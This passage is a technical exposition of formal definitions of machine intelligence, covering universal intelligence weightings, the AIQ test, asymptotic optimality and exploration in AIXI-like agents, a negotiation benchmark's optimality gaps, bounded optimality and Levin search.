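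In a game of two turns, each with two actions that pay either 0 or 1, the rules must fix two payments for the first turn and four for the second, two after each first action. That makes 64 possible games. Among the games where the first action paid, repeating it pays in exactly half, and so does switching. Every policy therefore averages 1/2 a turn across the 64 games. Hibbard's proof of the general result pairs each machine with another that differs in a single payment. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it collects that payment, and it never returns to the same state, so it cannot use what it has learned.

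Hibbard argues that the physical universe never repeats a state, because entropy is always rising somewhere, so the ban on repeated states may be less artificial than it looks. People learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. An even average over all rules doesn't reward noticing the resemblance, because for every game that continues a pattern it includes one that breaks it.

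Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, reply that intelligence applies only to worlds with some regularity, so an algorithm can be better than others on problems from those worlds and worse on the rest. A forum explainer, *what are the no free lunch theorems*, adds that a general AI has to perform well in only one universe, ours. Both replies preserve the idea of general intelligence, but they imply that any measure of it must rest on assumptions about the world. According to Pfister and Jud, assuming more regularities allows an algorithm to be more efficient but makes it more likely that the world does not have them.

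### Choosing the weights on purpose

One response is to look for a natural reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller assumed that the chance of one universal machine simulating another depends on the length of the translator, and looked for a distribution over machines that such switching would not change. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would exclude the strangest candidates, but someone has to pick the standard. The requirement can also still admit the machine behind the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.05, old programs need only about five extra bits on that machine, and the translator in the other direction can be short too if the enforced policy is simple.

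Symmetry removes one bias, because an agent that acts at random gets the middle score if every environment has a twin with reversed rewards and the same weight. But one could still give a quarter of the weight to chess and a quarter to its twin, where the aim is to lose. The ranking of agents would then depend mostly on skill at those two games.

Another option is to restrict the class of tasks. Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and actions, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating, and the maximum keeps the class finite, so complex environments could get more weight than simple ones. Hibbard wanted this because the programs in this measure serve as questions, and longer ones are usually harder, whereas Occam's razor favours short programs as answers.

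The weights could also come from the world. In a formula by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, sets out, environments and goals have separate weights:

Π(π) = the sum, over environments μ, goals g and time periods T, of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal *g* within it (these are not the earlier ν and γ). The formula doesn't fix these weights, but one could estimate them from how often each situation and goal occurs. Legg and Veness similarly suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in life. Weighting by frequency makes the choice less arbitrary, but a task that has never occurred would get almost no weight, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is much of what people mean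 by general intelligence. Pereyda (2025) instead places test domains in a space according to their measured complexity and dissimilarity, and scores a system by its ability across that space, though someone still has to choose how to measure both properties.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness took a more empirical approach. They picked a simple machine, built a test on it and checked whether the results made sense. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of *N* programs:

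AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (reward of π in program 1 + … + reward of π in program N)

The formula needs no explicit weights, because random bits produce short programs more often than long ones. Sampling also avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. An earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

The environments are programs in BF, a minimal language whose eight instructions move along a tape, change a number, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. On each turn the program can read the agent's actions, and it writes a reward between −100 and 100 followed by an observation. If a program only reads an action and writes it back, the reward depends on the action's number, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest reward. The test discards the roughly 10% of programs that exceed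 1,000 steps in any turn. One random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of all of a program's rewards, so that acting at random scores 0. The idea for this baseline came from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence*, which had proposed a test that could be stopped at any time.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for each except MC-AIXI, the slowest. After 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked as expected. Vadinský later repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), and the 2016 slides give the differences from the original scores. The table lists the agents from lowest score to highest.

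| Agent | How it chooses | Replication minus original |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | – |
| Freq | Takes the action with the best average reward and ignores observations | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action after each observation | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | As Q(0), but also passes credit back to earlier actions | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | As Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate | −1.1 |
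| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI with a learned model and sampled look-ahead | −4.3 |

Random scored 0. In the replication, the other five agents had mean scores between 25 and 60. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials. Its score also depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings, which averaged 47.5 over the longest trials. With settings that made the agent plan one turn ahead, the average was 39.8, and with two to five turns it was 49.5. This agrees with Legg and Hutter's argument that an agent that looks further ahead should rank higher.

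The sample still contains many trivial tasks. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer. They found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many programs with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. People may have no advantage in such environments. In a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small worlds with random transitions, people did no better than a basic Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure suited algorithms better than humans.

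### How stable the ranking is

Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations, and the order of reward and observation. They also tried discounting and a higher limit on computation. They report that the results remained qualitatively the same, except that agents learned more slowly when there were more actions and observations.

Vadinský confirmed this for the size of the observations, except that MC-AIXI moved in the ranking. Varying the number of actions between 2 and 20 symbols, instead of the standard 5, had a larger effect and changed the order of the agents. As the number of actions grew, scores fell for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI's fell most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to the five-symbol version. If so, some of the change reflects the tuning and not the agents' methods. The 2018 paper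 concludes that the test is reliable but depends on its reference machine, and that the small differences between agents may mean the test is not complex enough.

These are all changes within BF. Legg and Veness took some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried, but acknowledged that it was a single data point. A stronger check would run the same agents on an unrelated language, such as a Lisp-like one. Later work has mostly added agents instead. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, ran two neural-network learners, VPG and PPO, on the five-symbol BF machine. Given enough training, their best scores were similar to those of ordinary tabular Q-learning. With little training they did worse, though PPO improved faster than VPG. Neural networks can learn in far richer environments than tabular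 Q-learning can, so this similarity supports the suspicion that the test is too simple. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, added a neural-network version of Q-learning.

*SuperARC* (2026), by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a test for frontier models based on compression and prediction, again using the theory of program length to avoid questions with human-centred answers. The invariance theorem helps more with prediction than with action, though a constant number of bits can still matter for short sequences. A test of prediction alone also never requires an agent to explore, an objection Legg and Veness raised to an earlier sequence-based test.

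### Sampling games instead of programs

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed sampling environments that people already find meaningful. A program would generate games at random in a game description language, a notation for the rules. The complexity of a game is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of description. If the game includes a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts towards the length.

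The choice of language also affects the weights. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in one existing game language and six lines in another. If each extra bit halves a game's weight, tic-tac-toe could be prominent in a test that uses the second language and practically absent from one that uses the first.

The proposal handles learning differently from AIQ. Each agent has a fixed time budget and decides when to switch from practice to the scored phase. It cannot switch back, and only its average reward after the switch counts. Rewarding improvement could let an agent gain by playing badly at first, and counting every attempt would penalize exploration. Using the average also prevents a very fast random player from winning by finishing more games.

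Most random games would be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues argue that all agents will fail the impossible games and any minimally intelligent agent will learn the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the rest. The practice phase makes this more convincing, since an agent that is slow to learn a trivial game loses nothing if it masters it before switching.

They also suggested breaking an existing game such as Super Mario Bros into components and generating variations from them. Later experiments show why variations are useful. Delfosse and Blüml (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games in ways that should have made them easier. Trained agents failed to cross a road with no moving cars, or to catch the ball in Pong when the opponent was easier to beat. Testing only on the original games would have missed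 these failures. Delfosse argues that training and testing in the same environment is not enough to produce human-like intelligence.

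## Learning to act optimally in the limit

Universal intelligence is a weighted average of performance across environments, so its ranking of agents depends on the weights. A criterion that required success in every environment would need no weights. No agent can succeed in every environment from the first turn, because it must first learn which one it is in. But its mistakes could become rarer or smaller until they are negligible, whichever environment it is in.

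The quantity that has to shrink is the optimality gap. For a policy π in environment μ after history *h*, it is:

gap(π, μ, h) = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

V(π, μ, h) is the policy's value from that point on, and V*(μ, h) is the highest value any policy could have from there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the working playground slide with γ at 1/2, always climbing is the best policy, and the gap for always resting is 1/3 − 1/16, or about 0.27. When the gap is zero, no agent could do better. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence accepts this case in place of strongly superhuman performance.

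Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two ways for the gap to vanish. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its gap goes to zero in every one of them. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its gaps over all turns so far goes to zero:

(1/n) × (gap at turn 1 + … + gap at turn n) → 0 as n grows

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It has made 100 mistakes by turn 10,000 and 1,000 by turn one million, so the share of bad turns falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the average gap from optimal performance goes to zero. The gap itself does not converge to zero, because the agent always makes another serious mistake later. This agent is therefore weakly but not strongly optimal.

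### What is possible under which discounting

Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their results depend on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Weight of the reward on turn *t* | Strongly optimal agent | Weakly optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| γ to the power *t* (geometric) | None | Exists, but is incomputable |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | None | None |

The proof that no agent is strongly optimal uses two actions, up and down. In one environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must learn to play up there, and from some turn on it can never again explore down for long, because a long run of downs would reopen the gap between its value and the optimal value. A second environment is identical, except that a long enough run of downs after that turn makes down give a reward of 1 from then on. With γ at 0.95, a run of six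 is long enough, since five turns of reward 0 followed by a reward of 1 every turn are worth 0.77, compared with 0.5 for playing up. The agent never plays such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments, and in the second its gap stays at about 0.27 forever.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. An agent that acts partly at random can keep a small chance of exploring on every turn. This reduces expected reward only slightly, and the agent still explores infinitely often if the chance shrinks slowly enough. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter described an agent of this kind that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

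The second row of the table concerns agents that look further ahead as they age, much as they would under the 1/*i*² weights that Legg and Hutter once considered. At turn *t*, half of the remaining weight lies in the next *t* turns. An agent at turn 1,000 would have to explore for about 1,000 turns to rule out a reward that appears only after a long run of some unpromising action, and an agent at turn one million would have to explore for about a million. An agent that keeps doing this spends a fixed share of its life exploring, so its average gap stays above zero, but one that gives up may miss the reward.

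Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays fixed. With γ at 0.95, the next 90 turns always account for 99% of the value, so exploration can be brief. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent goes through a list of all the environments in the class and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. On turn *n* it also has a 1/*n* chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log *n* turns. By turn one million, around 14 bursts have taken up roughly 100 turns, or 0.01% of the total.

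This is enough because the true environment is on the list, so the agent can switch models only finitely many times before it keeps one for good. If acting on that model made the agent lose much reward, some short sequence of better actions would show that the model is wrong. The bursts keep recurring and eventually become longer than any such sequence, so one of them will contain it by chance. The agent would then drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had kept it for good.

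No computer can run this agent, because finding the first environment that fits is incomputable. No deterministic computable agent can be weakly optimal either, because, as before, one can build an environment around the agent's own program that defeats it. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very troubling, since the world is not usually adversarial, though an environment that contains other learning agents could be. They also note that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their agent for smaller classes of environments, such as those with finitely many states and simple rules.

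Under this criterion, the arbitrary choice of reference machine no longer matters in the limit, because the order of the list affects how fast the agent learns but not whether it succeeds. The choice of discount, also arbitrary, matters more because it now determines whether success is possible. Legg and Hutter had avoided choosing a discount by capping total reward, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that under the cap the impossibility results remain and their own positive result is lost.

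### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment where one action gives a reward of 1/2 on every turn and another begins a series of turns without reward, so long that starting it on turn *t* is worth at most 1/*t*.

Suppose that AIXI took the detour infinitely often. The same contradiction would arise as in the proof that AIXI is incomputable. AIXI's estimate of its future reward at the start of each detour would shrink towards zero, yet it could never fall below *w*/2, where *w* is the starting weight of the true environment, because AIXI could always get a reward of 1/2 per turn there. AIXI must therefore eventually stop taking the detour. Another environment could match this one until then and afterwards give a reward of 1 per turn for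 the action that AIXI no longer takes. In that environment, AIXI's gap is 1/2 forever.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The playground is a small example. An agent that has found the ladder broken might consider that someone will eventually repair it. The agent loses a little reward with each test, so it will keep testing only while its weights make a repair likely enough to justify the loss. If the repair comes after its last test, the agent keeps resting at the foot of the slide even though the slide now works, which leaves a gap of 0.27.

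This failure occurs on every reference machine, whereas the dogmatic priors described earlier require a specially chosen one. It arises because AIXI explores too little, not because of how it draws conclusions from evidence. A theorem of Hutter's implies that if AIXI learned from the history of another policy that explored thoroughly enough, its plans would become optimal wherever any agent's could.

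### Agents that keep exploring

One solution is BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore described in 2013, which follows the same plan as AIXI but interrupts it with scheduled bursts of exploration. It is weakly optimal even in environments that involve chance, as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

Thompson sampling has no separate exploration schedule. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current weights, and acts as if it were the true one until its horizon has passed. Then it draws again. If the drawn environment predicts rewards that are too high, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. If it predicts rewards that are too low, acting on it may not reveal the error, but the agent will eventually draw a more accurate environment and find the higher rewards. In the playground, an agent that gives a weight of 1% to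 the ladder having been repaired tests the ladder about once in every hundred draws. A deterministic environment never falls below its starting weight unless the evidence refutes it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the value Thompson sampling achieves goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, for any discount. However, the agent is not strongly optimal. When it samples a false environment, it follows the plan for that environment to the end of the horizon, even if the first step was already a waste. In one example, this makes the gap at least (γ − γ²)/2 infinitely often, which is 1/8 when the discount factor γ is 1/2.

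Thompson sampling meets a standard that AIXI fails, but it can lose much more reward early on. Suppose that in a row of 101 levers, the first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever gives 1, and the other 99 give nothing. With equal weights and γ at 0.95, AIXI pulls the first lever every time and loses 1 point over 100 turns compared with the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, which loses about 50 points. After that it loses nothing more, while AIXI continues to lose 0.01 per turn.

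*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports the same pattern for simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where one square gave a reward three-quarters of the time. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found that square before turn 50, and it started to perform well much later than the AIXI-like agent. It still beat Q-learning with random exploration, so it explored poorly only in comparison with a careful planner. An agent that learns to act optimally in the limit can take arbitrarily long to become competent, and a person judging its intelligence would see only its early behavior.

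### The trap

The criterion permits worse things than slow learning. Suppose that an agent has two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 1/2. In one environment, the right lever gives a reward of 1 on the turn it is first pulled and on every turn after that. In the other, pulling it once ends all reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it pulls the right lever. The table compares an agent that never pulls it with one that pulls it on turn 10.

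| | Right lever pays | Right lever is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Never pulls: reward in 1,000 turns | 500 | 500 |
| Never pulls: gap in the limit | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pulls on turn 10: reward in 1,000 turns | 995.5 | 4.5 |
| Pulls on turn 10: gap in the limit | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that pulls the lever is asymptotically optimal in both environments. In the trap it has lost nearly everything, but no policy could earn anything from there, so V* is also zero and there is no gap between V* and the agent's value. The cautious agent fails because it would miss the reward in the environment where the lever is good.

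Whether an agent is asymptotically optimal does not depend on how likely the trap is. If the agent has good reason to put the chance of a trap at 99%, pulling the lever earns an expected 14 points over 1,000 turns, while leaving it alone earns 500. AIXI would leave it alone if it assigned the same probabilities and discounted future rewards slowly enough. Most people would call that the intelligent choice, so AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is not always a defect.

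Lattimore and Hutter themselves noted that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and they considered this unavoidable for learning algorithms wherever some mistakes are permanent. This happens because the gap compares policies only from the present history onwards. Regret, a related measure, compares an agent's total reward with that of the best policy from the first turn, so it includes past mistakes. But by that measure no agent can learn to do well in every environment. For example, if one lever leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and a second environment swaps them, any fixed first choice loses a point on every turn in one of the two environments.

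*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that regret per turn goes to zero if the expected gap does, provided that the discount is well behaved and the environment satisfies a recoverability condition. Under this condition, an agent that switches to the best policy late can still regain most of the value. The condition is demanding under geometric discounting, because an agent with a fixed horizon needs recovery to keep getting faster.

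*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proves that any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, will with probability 1 be destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes, roughly, that the true environment does not offer the maximum reward forever, since an agent that already has the maximum has no reason to explore. Under this assumption, there is always some environment, consistent with everything seen so far, that gives more reward for an untried course of action, so the agent must eventually try it. The paper's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually perform about as well as the mentor.

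This is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a definition of intelligence in a world with irreversible accidents. The criterion is more plausible where an agent can undo its mistakes, as in a game it can restart.

### An agent that predicts its own returns

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all rely on models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI and presents it as the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. AIQI directly predicts each action's return, which is the total reward that will follow if it then acts as usual. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of return-predictors, which it updates by Bayes' rule as AIXI updates its mixture of environments. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

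The proof starts from a smaller gap. The one-step gap is what an agent could gain by choosing its next action better and then going back to its usual policy. AIQI's design makes this small, since choosing the next action well is all it tries to do. The global gap, the optimality gap defined above, allows for changing every later action too. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that the global gap now is at most the one-step gap now plus γ times the expected global gap one turn later, along a suitable course of actions. Applying this repeatedly over *L* turns gives:

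global gap ≤ γ^L + (one-step gap now) + γ × (expected one-step gap next turn) + … + γ^(L−1) × (expected one-step gap L−1 turns later)

With γ = 1/2, always resting on the working slide is worth 0.063 from the bottom, while climbing once and then always resting is worth 0.266, so the one-step gap there is 0.203. At the top the gap is 0, because either action sends the agent down. The best policy alternates between bottom and top, so the discounted sum of the gaps along its path is 0.203 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 0.271. This equals the global gap, 1/3 − 1/16, so the bound is exact in this case.

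If no one-step gap exceeds *d*, the global gap is at most *d*/(1 − γ), which is 20*d* when γ = 0.95. The one-step gaps have to be small both on the path the agent takes and on paths it could have taken. The random actions make this possible by giving every short sequence of actions some chance of occurring, so AIQI's predictions cannot stay badly wrong about any of them.

For any tolerance ε above zero, one can set up AIQI so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the theorem requires the agent to act randomly on at most one turn in 2,000, measure returns over 149 turns, sort them into 2,000 levels, and use predictors that each record a return only once every 226 turns. The spacing is necessary because the agent doesn't know a return until the turns it covers have passed. The gap may never reach zero because AIQI never stops taking random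 actions.

The main assumption is a "grain of truth": one of the return-predictors in the mixture must be exactly right about AIQI's returns in the true environment. This is circular, because those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The theorem also requires a discount that is geometric or falls faster, and AIQI must learn from its own experience. Given the history of another policy, it learns the value of that policy's actions and may then act badly, whereas AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same history if any agent could.

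AIQI has no protection from traps. With the settings above and two levers, it pulls the fatal one by accident about once in 4,000 turns, so its chance of surviving 10,000 turns is about 8%. While it survives, the danger adds only about 0.002 to its gap, because γ gives almost no weight to rewards more than 90 turns away.

### Planning a fixed number of steps

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has a model of the environment and a second model of its own behaviour. It picks its next action assuming it will afterwards behave as the second model predicts, rather than planning a whole course of action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

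Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour becomes as good as AIXI's. They had to assume that the agent's estimates are sensible even for actions it does not take, and conjectured that this assumption holds in all reasonable cases. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture for Self-AIXI and for every agent that plans a fixed number of steps, *k*, before relying on a prediction of its own behaviour.

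In their counterexample, always playing up earns *R* a turn, and always playing down eventually earns 1 a turn. They choose *R* between γ^(k+1) and γ^k. Self-AIXI plans one step, so *k* is 1, and with γ at 1/2, *R* must be between 1/4 and 1/2, say 0.4. They also choose a reference machine on which the agent's model of itself assigns high probability to playing up, and to returning to up after any *k* downs in a row. Under that model, the agent would return to up after playing down now, so playing down is worth at most about 1/4, and the agent plays up. Switching to down permanently would be worth more than 0.4, but the agent does not expect to keep playing down. Because it never plays down, it never sees evidence against this expectation, and its value stays at 0.4 when it could have approached 1.

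The agent in this example predicts its environment almost perfectly but is mistaken about itself, and the mistake persists even though the setup satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. The dogmatic prior that made AIXI rest forever worked in a similar way, through false beliefs about the world. Both examples need a specially built reference machine, so this one refutes a general guarantee without showing that such agents usually fail.

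There are two known remedies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to acting almost optimally according to their own beliefs if the number of planned steps grows without limit and the planning errors shrink to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds a small fixed rate of random actions to Self-AIXI and proves, using the same chain of one-step gaps, that the modified agent's gap eventually stays within a tolerance that depends on that rate.

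### The gap as a benchmark score

No finite test can establish asymptotic optimality, because an agent may improve or deteriorate after the test ends. But if the best possible value is known, a tester can measure how far an agent falls short of it over a fixed period. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, did this for price negotiation with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each language model bargained as buyer or seller in 1,800 episodes against a simulated counterpart whose price limit, urgency and stance, from conciliatory to aggressive, were hidden. Fixed probability rules decided the counterpart's offers and whether it accepted, and a language model put its moves into words.

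Since the designers wrote these rules, they could compute an oracle policy by working backwards from the last round, as AIXI does in its planning tree. The oracle has no access to the counterpart's hidden traits, but its calculation includes the probability of each combination of traits and how a counterpart with that combination would behave. The table gives results for some of the 13 models and for a simple program that gives up 30% of its remaining negotiating room with each offer.

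| Agent | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of the oracle's result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 56.6% |
| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 22.2% |

The simple program would tie for first place if judged by deals alone. The comparison with the oracle shows how much more money the agents could have made. Even the best of them had almost a quarter still to gain.

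Zhang and colleagues also split the gap into parts by giving models either the exact probabilities of the counterpart's traits, based on the negotiation so far, or the traits themselves. Both barely helped GPT-4o-mini, and 98% of its gap remained with the traits given, so its weakness was in choosing offers. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap, and the traits closed a further 130%, which took it past the oracle.

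A true optimality gap cannot be negative. The overshoot is possible because a model can have information about the traits that the oracle lacks, and because the oracle is computed on a simplified, discrete version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the oracle as optimal only for their simulator, not as a standard for negotiating with people. V* cannot be computed for a real negotiation because nobody can write down the rules by which a real supplier responds to offers.

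When the best possible performance is unknown, a tester can still put bounds on how far an agent falls short of it. If rewards cannot exceed 1 and an agent averages 0.7, its gap in average reward is at most 0.3. If another agent averages 0.8 on the same task, the gap is at least 0.1. TERMS-Bench also has an upper limit, because no agreement can give one side more than the distance between the two parties' price limits. Claude Opus 4.6 secured 69% of that distance on average, so no policy could have improved its result by more than 31 percentage points. For a task such as running a company or proving new theorems, the only certain upper limit may be far above anything achieved so far. The best known performance then gives a lower bound on an agent's gap, but the tester cannot tell how far either is from the best possible.

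## Optimal search and planning with limited computation

Every measure so far scores an agent's actions without counting the computation used to choose them. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing limits out of their definition. Ignoring computation is harmless in theorems about ideal agents, but it makes real machines impossible to rank. A short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, so it ranks above every grandmaster and chess computer if only its moves are judged. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

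Their remedy is to score a program by what it does on a particular machine. In a tournament, the perfect chess program runs out of time before making a move, so the policy it carries out is to make no move, and it loses. A machine can carry out only the policies that some program produces quickly enough, and these are far fewer than the computable ones.

### The best program for a given machine

Let V(l, M, E) be the expected score of program *l* running on machine M in a set of environments E, each with its own probability. Delays count, because the environment carries on while the program computes. The program is bounded-optimal if:

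V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

A machine with finite memory always has an optimal program, because it can hold only finitely many programs. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess against grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

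I. J. Good had instead proposed that, for each decision, the agent choose the line of computation with the best result after subtracting a penalty for the computation used. But choosing the best computation also takes computation, often more than the decision itself. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs, which leaves the designer to do the computation needed to find the best one.

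In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three routines for choosing an answer. The quick one takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then gives the best answer it has finished. If it runs only the medium routine, it has an answer ready half the time, so its average score is 0.25. The table shows some alternatives and repeats the calculation for a machine twice as fast.

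| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No program beats 0.25 on the original machine or 0.455 on the faster one. The medium routine alone is bounded-optimal on the original machine but not on the faster one, where the slow routine does better.

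Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. It could use 40 neural networks, and those with longer running times were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The designer does not need to know in advance how good each routine is. If a learning procedure finds routines within 0.01 of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within 0.01, the assembled program will very probably score no more than 0.03 below the bounded-optimal one.

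Bounded optimality describes how well a program suits its machine, so it is not a scale of intelligence. A merely good program on a supercomputer may outscore the best possible program for a pocket calculator at everything, yet only the calculator's program is bounded-optimal. The score V(l, M, E) ranks the two correctly, but someone has to choose the environments and their probabilities, which brings back the problem of how to weight them.

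### Optimal up to a faster machine

Since a small change in hardware can change which program is best, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let W(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program *l* gets on machine M in any environment of complexity *n*. The program meets the standard if there are fixed numbers *k* and n₀ such that:

W(l, kM, n) ≥ W(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above n₀

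Here *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster. Once environments are complex enough, the program's worst result on the faster machine is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time because the programs themselves decide how long to compute.

A single program can meet this standard whatever the deadline. Russell and Subramanian build it by taking the best program for each of the known deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and running them one after another. None of the three routines above finishes within 1 second, the quick routine is best for 2 and for 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8. The combined program therefore runs the quick routine twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick answer after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. On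 the original machine, a bounded-optimal program that runs quick and then medium has its answers after 2 and 7 seconds. At any deadline, the combined program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the bounded-optimal program's on the original machine, and its average is 0.55 against 0.25.

The general argument is similar. Suppose a rival on the original machine answers at time *t*. One of the doubling deadlines lies between *t* and 2*t*, and the program for that deadline gives an answer at least as good. Together, the programs up to and including that one take less than twice that deadline, so less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast finishes them by time *t*. This works if a signal marks the deadline; otherwise, the program must also be given the answer quality at which to stop.

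A factor of four is modest, but the definition allows any fixed *k*. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method whose constant factor usually is enormous. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number, since multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. Levin search tries every possible program and gives short ones more time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

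1. In phase *i*, take every program shorter than *i* bits.
2. Run each program of length *l* for 2^(i−l) steps.
3. Check the program's output, and stop if it is a correct answer.
4. If no answer is correct, go on to phase *i* + 1, which gives every program twice as long.

As in the universal prior, the shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^i steps.

Suppose that a 20-bit program can find and check the answer in 1,000 steps. In phase 30 it gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps, which is enough. That phase takes up to 2³⁰ steps, about 1.07 billion, and the earlier phases together take up to as many again. If all the programs instead run side by side without restarting, the guarantee is simpler. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives it as:

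time of Levin search ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

Here l(p) is the length in bits of any program *p* that solves the problem. For a 20-bit program, the factor 2^l(p) is 1,048,576, so if the program takes one second, Levin search may take about 12 days.

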